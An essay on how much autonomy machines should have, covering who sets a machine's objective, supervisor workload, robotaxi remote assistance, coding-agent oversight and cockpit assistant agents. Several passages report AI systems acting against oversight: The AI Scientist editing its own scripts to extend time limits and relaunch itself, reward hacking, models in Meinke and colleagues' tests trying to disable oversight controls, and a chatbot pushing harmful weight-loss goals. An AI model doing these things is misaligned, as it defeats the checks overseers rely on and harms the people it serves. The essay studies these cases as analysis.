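The ethical argument against letting a machine set its own objective is that it might set a harmful one, and people should not build a machine that might do this. The first premise is hard to deny, but the second is too strict, because almost any powerful machine might harm people, and objectives that people set have unforeseen consequences too. A better argument would show that reserving the objective for people makes harm less likely, or easier to correct, than letting the machine choose.

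Forbidding a machine to set its own objective removes one source of harm, since a machine that only takes orders will not decide for itself to attack a town. But a person can order the attack, or can word a harmless order so carelessly that the machine does damage carrying it out. Adewumi and colleagues describe a version of this problem in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The program may find ways of scoring highly that its designers never intended, which engineers call reward hacking. This happens because the designers' measure does not match what they wanted, not because the program has chosen a new objective.

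Constraints can fail in the same way as objectives. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI and two universities built to carry out machine-learning research from start to finish. Each experiment had a time limit, and the system edited its own scripts to change the limit. It also added a command that made a script relaunch itself, which caused an uncontrolled series of restarts. People had chosen the research topic, so the system remained semi-autonomous in the work-system sense.

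Adewumi and colleagues worry most about an AI that replaces its human-given goal with one that is bad for humanity. But they also think that weapons that can adapt to their surroundings would be an existential threat without responsible human oversight, even if those weapons could not develop their own objectives. Their argument therefore supports overseeing machines while they work more strongly than it supports the Munich group's rule about who sets the objective.

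One reply to the ethical reason is that a truly autonomous machine would have to be ethical. Adewumi and colleagues attribute this argument to Hooker and Kim, who use "autonomy" in Kant's sense of following a moral law. Adewumi and colleagues object that people are autonomous and still start wars. A Kantian could reply that people who start unjust wars are not acting autonomously. This would answer the objection but make the argument useless to an engineer, because a machine could set its own objective, and so meet the 2009 definition, without being autonomous in Kant's sense.

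### Usefulness without obedience

The pragmatic argument depends on the premise that a machine can serve people only if it is under their authority. Wild bees are a counterexample to the general principle. A fruit grower has no authority over them, but they pollinate the trees while collecting food for themselves. A machine with its own objectives might be useful in the same way if its work happened to produce something people wanted. Research is the most plausible case, since universities already pay scientists to choose their own questions.

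Some computer scientists are trying to build machines like this. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, survey agents that generate their own goals and learn to achieve them. They call these agents autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "goal", and define a goal g as a pair:

g = (z, R)

Here z is a compact description of the goal, such as a target position for a block, and R is a function that measures progress towards it. In ordinary reinforcement learning an engineer supplies the reward, whereas an autotelic agent picks a goal and generates its own reward by measuring its progress. Some agents pick goals of intermediate difficulty or goals unlike those they have already reached. Others favour goals on which their performance is changing fastest, which steers them away from goals they have mastered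 and goals they cannot yet learn.

Colas and colleagues compare the ideal autotelic agent to a curious scientist who sets an agenda without instruction. Most of the agents in their survey fell far short of this ideal because engineers had specified the possible goals or the reward functions in advance. *The Artificial Experimentalist* (2026) reports that researchers have nevertheless used the methods behind such agents to discover behaviours of protocells, which are simple chemical models of living cells, and to explore the networks through which genes regulate one another.

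Language models can now choose a research question as well. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), a coding agent thought of a question, carried out the study on a laptop and wrote the paper. All five runs produced a revised paper without research input from people, and AI reviewers judged the papers at or near the standard of an academic workshop. However, a person had written the one or two sentences that set the research area, and when Fujimura changed them during development, the agent's candidate questions shifted considerably. Because the reviewers were AI models and read only the papers, their verdict is weak evidence that people would value the work.

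The evidence is better for systems that work on assigned problems than for those that find their own. *ScientistTwo* (2026) calls its system "fully autonomous", although a human expert provides the initial problem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that this system beat the published method on 86 of 107 problems taken from conference papers. Nine people reviewed 33 of the papers the system wrote and rated them about as highly as accepted papers written by humans. Another system looked for its own problems, extracting about 6,500 candidates from 51,000 papers. It selected 77 results by automated grading, but experts reviewed only fifteen, and one result was already known.

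Having humans choose the problems does not guarantee valuable answers either. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes how an AI screened 700 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Graders checked 200 candidate solutions and found 63 correct but only 13 meaningful.

### What machines choose

A machine that picked its own questions would need a way to tell which ones were worth asking. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that current systems choose problems badly because of the McNamara fallacy, the mistake of considering only what is easy to measure.

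*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared how 175 people and five language models chose goals in a game about brewing potions. On each turn, the player chose one of six potions and tried to discover its recipe. Players did not have to learn all six recipes and did not know that they would later be tested on every one. People tended to learn the recipes gradually and then rehearse them in cycles. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B favoured the easier potions and kept brewing ones they had already solved. They succeeded more often than people during the game, but their scores dropped in the test.

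Gemini 2.5 Pro explored more widely and scored almost perfectly in the test, so poor goal selection is not a fixed limitation of language models. The models tested date from 2025, and choosing among six potions is much simpler than choosing a research topic. The lack of variety may be a more lasting problem. Separate runs of the same model behaved alike, while people differed a great deal, so a thousand copies of one model might all investigate much the same thing. Molinaro and colleagues caution against letting current models replace people in choosing goals, but they add that matching people is not always desirable. A machine that pursued only the questions people would have asked would speed up research but add few new ideas.

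With less guidance, a small model chose very ordinary tasks. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let an agent propose its own tasks when its user had none. It wrote a calculator, a password generator and a leap-year checker, all common exercises in its training data. Nachkov and colleagues think training could improve its choices, since the model had not been trained to generate tasks. They also point out that an agent's goals are always limited by its implementation or by its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before it starts.

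The experiment in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) shows how hard it is to remove those limits. Its system prompt told each agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. But the same prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and required it to initiate all activity itself. An operator had also started the system and was hosting it.

The Munich group could reply that all these agents are still under human authority, because people decide to run them, keep the results they like and can switch them off. On this view, the agents show that people can give a machine a lot of freedom to choose its goals and still benefit, but not that a machine outside human authority can be useful.

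This reply preserves part of the pragmatic reason. Schulte and colleagues wrote that machines outside people's authority are of no use and that people do not need them. The bees show that the first claim is too strong, but the second is more convincing, because a research agent that people can stop should be able to make the same discoveries as one they cannot.

### Questioning an order

In 2016, Schulte's group wrote that a cognitive agent working as a human's partner must not have the authority to "define or even question" the work objective, and that the human always has the final authority to decide.

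The uncrewed aircraft of 2009 could refuse a mission if they lacked the resources for it. This need not contradict the later rule, since an agent can report that a mission is impossible without disputing its purpose. Still, it is strange that an aircraft among the supporting means could turn down an order, while an agent in the operating force, which is supposed to understand and pursue the whole objective, could not question one.

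Suppose an assistant agent on the flight to Hamburg finds that the airline has ordered the crew to deliver medical supplies to the wrong city. The flight is feasible because there is enough fuel and the weather is good. If the agent may not question the objective, it has to help deliver the supplies to people who did not ask for them. A human first officer would be expected to speak up, and the captain would still decide what to do. Humans can likewise keep final authority while letting the agent question the objective. Banning such questions also makes badly specified orders harder to catch, and these orders can cause harm even when only people set objectives.

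Onken had been more flexible in 2002, when he remarked that higher human authority is not always the best solution. The 2009 paper likewise allowed for an assistant that takes full authority if the pilot is incapacitated. If a pilot collapsed on the way to attack a target, the agent might have to abandon the attack and find a hospital near a runway. Under the 2016 rule, the agent could not change its objective by itself, though whoever had ordered the mission could send a new one if the radio link still worked.

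The best argument for the ban is that advice can amount to control. Molinaro and colleagues cite research in which people readily followed personal advice from chatbots even though it did not improve their well-being. They also cite Tessa, a wellness chatbot suspended by the US National Eating Disorders Association after the chatbot began suggesting weight-loss goals to users with eating disorders. Tessa could influence users' objectives without having any authority over them. An agent that questioned every mission might in practice choose the missions, with a person approving each choice.

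Designers could reduce this risk by letting the agent raise a doubt once, with its evidence, and then requiring it to carry out the human's decision. The agent could point out the wrong city but could not keep arguing for a different flight.

### Limiting what a machine can do

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Hugging Face, also opposes full autonomy but defines it differently. It describes a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and execute its own code "beyond predefined constraints", and places this agent at the top of a five-level scale. At the bottom level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. As the levels rise, the model chooses among paths, then decides how to use tools, then decides which steps to take and when to stop, but developers have written all the functions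 it can call. At the top level, the model can write new functions.

Mitchell and colleagues' sample code for the top level starts from a user's request, so the Munich group would call this agent semi-autonomous. Conversely, a machine that had replaced its operators and set its own objective, but could act only through a fixed menu of commands, would be autonomous by the Munich group's definition but not by Mitchell's. The Munich group is trying to control a machine's purposes, while Mitchell and colleagues are trying to control the means available to it.

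Mitchell and colleagues give a practical argument for limiting the means an agent can use. Developers who know every function an agent can call can block dangerous ones, such as sending data to strangers. An agent that writes its own functions can create security breaches that nobody foresaw, and steps that are safe individually can combine to do harm. The researchers reviewed products, industry surveys, news and research to see how autonomy affects values such as privacy, safety and efficiency. They concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control, and that semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

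Their review did not measure how often agents at each level cause accidents. Their main historical example is from 1980, when, by their account, US warning computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. Those computers were not fully autonomous, since they were not writing new code or setting objectives. The case shows the value of an independent human check on any system with such serious consequences, however little autonomy it has.

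The definition also depends heavily on the phrase "beyond predefined constraints". Coding agents now routinely write and run new programs, and Fujimura used an off-the-shelf one. Nobody can predict all the code such an agent will write, but if a developer confines it to one folder and cuts off its internet access, the code cannot reach much. To follow Mitchell and colleagues' advice, a developer would have to decide which constraints are tight enough.

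Mitchell and colleagues consider the argument that fully autonomous AI could help people understand human intelligence or solve problems such as hunger and climate change. They answer that developers can pursue these benefits while people keep some control. Adewumi and colleagues, who cite this analysis in support, respond to the objection that progress would be faster without people by arguing that removing people would make them redundant and take away their sense of value. They identify a harm of full autonomy but do not show that it would outweigh the benefit of faster progress.

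### Keeping the ability to intervene

The British government has called for human control in broader terms. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham said on 30 November that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. The first of its four guardrails would be that AI does what people want and that they can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others cover openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good.

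The first guardrail requires more than the work-system definition does. Burnham's main concern was AI that improves itself without human direction. Suppose a company told an AI system to build a better successor, the successor built another, and nobody could follow the changes. The Munich group would call the first system semi-autonomous because a person gave it the objective. It would still fail Burnham's test because nobody could tell whether the work was going wrong.

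It would also fail if people noticed a problem but could not stop the machine. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations". The institute also said there was no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

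Adewumi and colleagues cite tests by Meinke and colleagues in which advanced models tried to disable oversight controls after experimenters strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. These results weaken the argument that people can always switch off a machine that chooses its own goals. However, the experimenters had supplied the goal, so a rule that only people may set objectives would not have prevented the attempts.

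## Does a more independent machine lighten the supervisor's work?

People can intervene in a machine's work only if someone is keeping track of it, and keeping track is also work. If Schulte, Meitinger and Onken are right that every useful machine is semi-autonomous, then every useful machine has a human supervisor. The 2009 paper predicts that the supervisor's job will get harder, rather than easier, as the machine needs less help.

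### The circle of growing automation

Schulte and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which engineers automate a task and the operator who used to do it supervises the machine instead. As engineers automate more tasks, the operator has to supervise more machines, and more complicated ones, until the workload is too high and errors follow. Designers respond by automating more and giving the machines more authority, which leaves the operator with even more to supervise. The Munich group wanted to break the circle by giving the operator an assistant agent as a partner.

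This circle depends on employers' decisions as well as on technology. When a machine needs less attention, its operator has time to spare, and the employer decides whether to fill that time with more machines. An employer who left the operator with a quiet job would avoid the overload but face a different problem, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 in "Ironies of Automation".

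Bainbridge observed that designers often automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, and then leave them the tasks the designers cannot work out how to automate. The operators are left mostly to watch the automation and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching a display on which almost nothing happens, however hard they try. Taking over requires skill, but operators lose their skill when a machine does the job every day. Failures also tend to happen in unusual conditions, so an operator who steps in after weeks of routine may face an especially difficult case. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which hardly ever needs a human, may require the greatest investment in training.

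Schulte and colleagues worried about overloaded operators, but Bainbridge's argument applies even to operators with too little to do. The same operator can face both problems in one shift, because a quiet afternoon can turn into an emergency within a minute.

### How many machines can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers use a simple formula, called fan-out, to estimate how many robots or vehicles one person can handle:

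FO = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can run by itself before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring it back to that level. Suppose an uncrewed aircraft can fly for four minutes before it needs one minute of attention. The operator can attend to four other aircraft while the first one flies by itself, so the fan-out is 4/1 + 1 = 5.

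Each such aircraft takes one minute of the operator's time in every five, so five of them keep the operator busy constantly. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, an operator can manage three aircraft, which take up 60% of the time, but not four, which take up 80%.

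Now suppose better software extends the neglect time to nine minutes. Each aircraft then takes up 10% of the operator's time instead of 20%, so an operator with three aircraft is busy only 30% of the time. But if the employer assigns six, the operator is busy 60% of the time, the same as before. The formula therefore supports both the engineers' promise and the Munich group's fear, because the supervisor's workload depends on how many machines there are as well as how much work each one takes to supervise.

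The original formula assumes that the operator notices every problem at once and is free to deal with it. Cummings and Mitchell dropped this assumption by adding waiting time, WT:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each aircraft in the first example waits one minute for attention, the fan-out falls from 5 to 4/(1 + 1) + 1 = 3. To get it back to 5, engineers would have to double the neglect time to eight minutes.

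An aircraft may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. In the second case, the operator has lost situation awareness, which consists of perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. Both overwork and boredom can cause this loss.

Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays in a simulator. Twelve people, most of them military officers or trainees, each supervised four uncrewed aircraft on missions to attack air defences. Each person completed an easier session with seven events that required a change of plan and a harder one with thirteen. The participants were in four groups of three, each with a different kind of software support:

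- a table of times and targets
- the same information as a graphical timeline
- a timeline that also highlighted busy periods and recommended schedule changes
- a timeline with software that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds

Waits averaged 264 seconds when operators failed to notice a problem and 35 seconds when problems queued. In the harder sessions, including the waits lowered the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The drop was smallest with the most automated version, which supports the view that more automation helps. But the version that recommended schedule changes, which was supposed to reduce workload, did badly. Operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft, and long queues built up.

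With only three people in each group, a single unusual operator could have affected the comparison, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from so few. They also intended their formula to give an upper limit, not a staffing level. It is mainly useful for showing that a supervisor's attention can run out even when the interactions are short.

### Taking over after a failure

The fan-out calculation uses one figure for interaction time, as if all problems took about the same time to solve. But as machines improve, they handle the easy cases themselves and pass on the hard ones, often to someone who has not been following events. Psychologists call the resulting difficulty the out-of-the-loop performance problem.

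In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested how people take over a navigation task when automation fails. An expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists, made or recommended the decisions until it failed and participants had to decide for themselves. Those with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Participants lost less awareness if the design had left them more control beforehand. Endsley and Kiris thought the loss most likely occurred because participants were passively receiving answers instead of actively working them out.

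In a later experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), thirty people did a simulated control task with different parts of the work assigned to a computer. Performance improved most when the computer carried out the actions, but people also recovered worst from automation failures in these conditions. When the computer chose among the options, people reported less workload and were more aware of the situation, but performance hardly improved. Designers therefore cannot predict the effect on the supervisor from the amount of automation alone.

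Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments to look for an overall pattern. They ranked automation as higher if it did more at a given stage of the work or covered later stages, from gathering information through to acting on it. The results pointed in different directions:

| Outcome | Effect of more automation |
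|---|---|
| Routine performance | Clearly better |
| Workload while the automation works | Lower, but less consistently |
| Situation awareness | Worse |
| Performance after a failure | Worse |

The losses were most likely when the automation moved from analysing information to choosing what to do. A machine that can fly a whole mission is well past that point. On this evidence, its supervisor would have an easier job than a pilot on most days but a harder one when something went wrong, a difference that a monthly average of workload would hide.

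Johnson (2025) still cites this trade-off as an established finding. Jamieson and Skraaning are more sceptical. They accept that Onnasch and colleagues selected their studies reasonably, but doubt that such data can predict performance in a complex workplace. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers would learn more by studying complex systems directly and then working towards general principles.

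This is a serious objection because the experiments get their precision by simplifying the work. Experimenters can give people the same task with different automation to tell what caused a change in performance. But a participant who learned the task that morning is a poor substitute for an operator with ten years of experience. Experimenters also have to schedule failures within a short session, whereas a real operator may wait years for one. It is unclear which way these differences bias the results, because experience might help real operators recover from a failure, while years without one might make them less ready.

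Automation can also slow a person's other work when nothing fails. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, had twelve pilots follow a flight path, watch a panel of lights and gauges, and attack ground targets in a simulator. The pilots always did the first two jobs by hand. They either attacked the targets by hand, left the whole attack to the computer, or let the computer find and identify the target while they decided when to fire. They followed the flight path more accurately with either form of automation than when they did everything by hand. But they responded faster to the lights and gauges when they decided when to fire than when the computer handled the whole attack.

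Hancock's explanation is that automating a task turns it into a monitoring task. Pilots who no longer fired the weapon still had to check that the computer was firing correctly. The experiment partly created this burden, because Hancock told the pilots they would have to report how many targets the computer had correctly destroyed. Less conscientious pilots might have ignored the targets and watched the gauges more closely, which would have reduced their work but left the weapon unsupervised.

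Drivers of partly automated cars face the same temptation. The car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies found unsuitable levels of mental workload, while others found levels similar to manual driving. Some studies also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often.

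*How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) describes how carmakers tried to keep drivers attentive. In about 2017, a Tesla that could not detect the driver's hands on the wheel displayed a message, then flashed, beeped, slowed down and finally turned on its hazard lights, all within about 37 seconds. The paper also surveys influential research on keeping supervisors engaged. Around 70% or more of the studies suggested supporting the supervisor's understanding of the system, while fewer than 5% suggested avoiding the supervisory role altogether.

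### Remote staff for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies have their cars request help so that no driver has to watch constantly. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. If all the cars were in service at once, each could use, on average, at most about 84 seconds of an agent's time per hour.

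When a car meets a situation it may not be able to handle, it sends a question to a shared pool of agents, who are not assigned to watch particular cars. One of them replies with information or advice, usually within seconds. The car may reject the advice, and it often solves the problem before the answer arrives. Sheridan's supervisor monitors the automation and decides when to intervene, but here the car does most of the monitoring and determines when to involve a person. This spares the agents the tedious watching that Bainbridge described, but it works only if the car detects when it needs help.

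A more independent machine also needs good advice from the people supervising it. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies about their remote staff. His office's resulting report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), describes a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote agent, although the companies had told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

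In their replies, the companies describe different ways of organising the job. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless lorries, puts its remote staff on 12-hour shifts and says that a lorry will find a safe place to stop if nobody answers. May Mobility gives its staff a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Tesla lets its operators drive a car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour. Zoox tracks how busy its remote staff are and can add staff or take robotaxis out of service when the load gets too high, which in effect enforces a limit on busy time like the 70% limit that Cummings and Mitchell discuss.

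All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene. Without that figure, outsiders cannot calculate a neglect time or tell whether 43 cars per agent is a light or heavy load. Waymo says its cars make far fewer requests per mile than they used to, but gives no number. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles caused about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. This shows that the cars have learned to handle one common problem, but not whether the total number of interactions has fallen.

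In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left many Waymo cars needing help at the same time. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the outage affected nearly a third of the city. The cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent an agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and the requests came in faster than the agents could answer. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion, and Waymo eventually suspended the service.

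The fan-out formula treats vehicles as independent, with problems that arise at different times. A blackout gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once, so a staffing level that works on an ordinary day can fail. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is hard for agents who answer each car's question separately. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He blamed an "operational management failure", saying Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service earlier.

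### People who supervise coding agents

Coding agents provide more data about what supervisors do, because the software logs each approval and interruption. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, including many with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can approve everything automatically.

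New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests they were still supervising it. They interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the time from when the agent starts work until it stops because it has finished, has a question or has been interrupted.

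Anthropic infers that people learn to watch the work and step in when something goes wrong instead of approving every step. It acknowledges another possible explanation, that experienced users attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. If users have become better supervisors, the same task should take them less effort, but harder tasks might leave them with as much to do as before.

Turn length is roughly equivalent to neglect time. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so users usually had little time to do anything else. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. During turns that long, a user could supervise several agents if the agents did not all stop at once.

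Like a robotaxi, Claude Code can ask for help. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches. Such questions save the user from spotting every problem, but each one interrupts whatever the user is doing.

These logs cover real work on a scale that no laboratory could match, but they do not record attention. Someone who has turned on automatic approval may be reading every line or may not be watching at all. The study also did not measure how tired or overloaded users felt, or how many of the agent's mistakes they missed. Its data come from one company's products in late 2025 and early 2026. Software is also unusually easy to check, since a programmer can run it and see whether it works. A lawyer may need nearly as long to verify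 an agent's contract as to write one.

Approval can also become a habit. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93% of the agent's permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show whether users read the requests, because a good agent would deserve approval most of the time. A researcher could test this by inserting some harmful requests and measuring how often users reject them. The programmer Simon Willison thinks that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them behave safely.

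### Is the circle vicious?

Waymo and Anthropic both responded to overworked supervisors by automating more, as Schulte and colleagues would have predicted. After the blackout, Waymo began giving its cars more information about power cuts so they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. Anthropic introduced an "auto mode", in which a second program checks each of the agent's actions for signs of danger. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, users could not start a large task and walk away under the old default, because the agent kept asking for approval.

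More automation creates a vicious circle only if it adds more work for the supervisor than it removes. Waymo's change probably removes more, because its cars had been sending requests for confirmation of something they could already do. Auto mode is harder to judge. It spares users many routine decisions, but Willison notes that it would have allowed the action in 11% of the cases he discusses. Users who have stopped checking each step may be slow to notice such actions.

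IJtsma and Hargis (2026), in *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination*, explain why the new work can be hard to foresee. People who work with a robot have to follow what it is doing, predict what it will do next and redirect it when necessary. This coordination takes more effort than it would with a human colleague because robots can take instructions too literally and handle unusual situations badly. IJtsma and Hargis cite earlier research in which greater autonomy often added supervisory demands instead of reducing workload. They want designers to count coordination as work in its own right before building the robot.

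The best case for automation is that it reduces the total amount of human work, even if each supervisor has to concentrate just as hard. Waymo has 70 agents on duty at all times, which comes to about 11,800 hours of remote assistance a week, and its cars provide more than 400,000 rides in that time. That is about 34 rides for each hour of assistance, far more than any taxi driver could manage. Even if the agents' work were much more tiring than driving, there would be much less of it per passenger.

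This calculation leaves out other work. Waymo says that remote agents are a relatively small part of the staff supporting its fleet, which also includes mechanics, cleaners and people who maintain the chargers. Some of the burden also falls on people outside the company, since Waymo has trained more than 25,000 police officers, firefighters and other emergency workers to deal with its cars. A fair comparison with ordinary taxis would count all these people, as well as those who clean and repair the taxis.

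Data from Anthropic's own staff provide some evidence that supervision can get lighter as results improve. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But an engineer who then ran twice as many sessions would have intervened more in total, 6.6 times instead of 5.4. Anthropic did not report how many sessions each engineer ran or how long the interventions took.

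## Does it help to give the supervisor a machine partner?

Schulte, Meitinger and Onken proposed breaking the circle by putting a cognitive agent beside the operator, in the operating force, to help supervise. If the operator were in charge of six uncrewed aircraft, the agent would monitor all six, take the mission's purpose into account and point out what the operator had missed.

### Sharing the objective

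A machine partner pursues the same work objective as the operator, while a supervised machine may have different goals. Brand and Schulte (2021), in *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews*, point out that automation limited to a sub-task cannot prevent errors about the objective. Suppose a tired crew on a flight to Hamburg programs a route to Hanover. The autopilot will fly to Hanover without a fault. A partner given Hamburg as the destination could detect the mistake.

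Cooperation also requires the machine and the person to check each other. Schulte and colleagues adopted principles from the aviation researcher Charles Billings that team members should be actively involved, keep one another informed, monitor one another and know one another's intentions. To meet these principles, an agent has to compare the pilot's actions with the expected ones. When the two negotiate who does what, the agent might offer to plan a new route while the pilot talks to air traffic control.

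Partners who share an objective can still disagree. Two pilots who both want to reach Hamburg safely can disagree about whether to fly around a storm. A pilot and an agent can disagree in the same way, and then the pilot decides.

### Onken's two requirements

Onken set out two requirements for such an assistant in the early 1990s. In the 2009 wording, the first is that the assistant must assess the situation itself and do its best to ensure that the operator attends to "the objectively most urgent task". The second, which is optional, is that if the assistant can reliably tell that the operator is overloaded, it must do its best to turn the situation into one the operator can handle normally.

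The assistant guides the pilot's attention first because this leaves the work with the pilot. If it took over whenever it detected a problem, the pilot would soon be out of the loop.

In *Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions*, Lenz and Onken (2000) give an earlier and more demanding version of the first two rules. Designers had to ensure that the system guided the crew's attention to the most urgent task and automatically made any overload manageable. By 2009, the assistant only had to do this as well as it could, and it had to diagnose overload reliably before relieving the operator. The weaker wording is more realistic, because nobody can guarantee where a pilot's attention will go, and an assistant that wrongly diagnosed overload would take work away from a pilot who was coping. Brand and Schulte add a third rule, which lets the assistant take over a task as a last resort if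 the human cannot do it and the consequences of failure would be too serious.

The word "objectively" makes the first requirement hard to meet, because an assistant can rank tasks only by its own model of the mission. If the crew smells smoke that the aircraft has no sensor for, the assistant may direct their attention to an overdue radio call instead.

### CASSY and CAMA

The Munich group's first assistant of this kind was CASSY, which supported airline pilots flying by instruments. According to *The Cognitive Cockpit Assistant Systems CASSY/CAMA*, the group tested it extensively in a simulator and then on ATTAS, a research aircraft of the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Schulte and colleagues date the successful flight test to 1994 and call CASSY the world's first prototype of its kind.

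Its successor, CAMA, was for military transport crews, who fly part of a mission in ordinary airspace and part at low level through hostile territory. CAMA compared the pilot's actions with a model of the behaviour that handbooks and air traffic rules prescribe and a model of the individual pilot's habits. When the pilot did something unexpected, CAMA classified it as either an error or an intention. For an error, it gave a warning and proposed a correction. For an intention, it changed its own plan to match, so the pilot did not have to explain.

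A partner is most useful in making this classification, but it can also do harm if it classifies wrongly. If a pilot turned off course to avoid a storm and CAMA classified the turn as an error, the pilot would get an unnecessary warning at a busy moment. If the pilot turned by mistake and CAMA classified the turn as intentional, CAMA would adapt its plan to the mistake and give no warning.

Lenz and Onken describe simulator trials in November 1997 and May 1998, in which ten German Air Force transport pilots each flew a full mission three times. The pilots flew past missile sites to a drop zone and back, while the experimenters added bad weather, crossing traffic and changes of destination. The pilots then rated CAMA on scales from 1 (best) to 7. Lenz and Onken conclude from the ratings that CAMA increases flight safety, mission efficiency and the chance of survival. However, the ratings measure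 only the pilots' opinions, and Lenz and Onken give no results from comparable flights without CAMA. Flight tests on ATTAS began in March 2000, but the published in-flight ratings came from only four pilots.

The Munich engineers have also been inconsistent in how they classify CAMA. In 2002, Onken placed it among the operation-supporting means. The 2009 paper, which Onken co-wrote, says that both CASSY and CAMA can be regarded as part of the operating force, although neither fully followed the stricter design philosophy that the group developed later.

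CAMA could reasonably be called either a tool or a partner. Like a tool, it could operate the aircraft's controls when the pilot asked, and it calculated routes that the pilot could accept, change or reject. It also held information about the mission's objectives, monitored the pilot and gave warnings without being asked, which fits the group's description of a partner. Because the same software could act in both ways within a minute, the distinction is easier to apply to a single exchange between pilot and machine than to a whole system.

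### An assistant for helicopter crews

Meanwhile, the Munich group was improving the machines the operator commanded. In Uhrmann and Schulte's task-based guidance, a helicopter commander gives an uncrewed aircraft a task, such as scouting a route, instead of a list of waypoints. An agent on board works out the steps and shows the commander the plan for approval. In simulated transport missions, one commander in a two-seat cockpit could direct three uncrewed aircraft this way.

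A pilot can give each aircraft its own task or give one task to a team of aircraft that divide the work among themselves. In *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation*, Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte (2021) discuss several such arrangements and test the most promising one with expert German Air Force pilots. They describe the human as a supervisor, so "teaming" here does not make the pilot and the aircraft partners in the 2009 sense.

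Task-based guidance reduces the effort of directing each aircraft, but according to Brand and Schulte, it also turns the commander into a mission manager who has to keep track of events in several places and has less attention left for the helicopter. The other pilot, who is flying it, takes on more of the work. This is a small version of the circle described in the 2009 paper, and Brand and Schulte followed that paper's recommendation by adding an agent that acts as a third crew member.

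Their agent uses a model of every task the crew might have to do. It infers what each pilot is currently doing from button presses, speech and eye movements, and compares this with the mission plan. The model lists the demands of each task on eight mental resources, such as seeing where things are, listening to speech and using the hands. Two tasks that both need the eyes conflict more than a visual task and a spoken one. The agent combines the demands of simultaneous tasks to estimate the present workload and predict peaks in the next few minutes.

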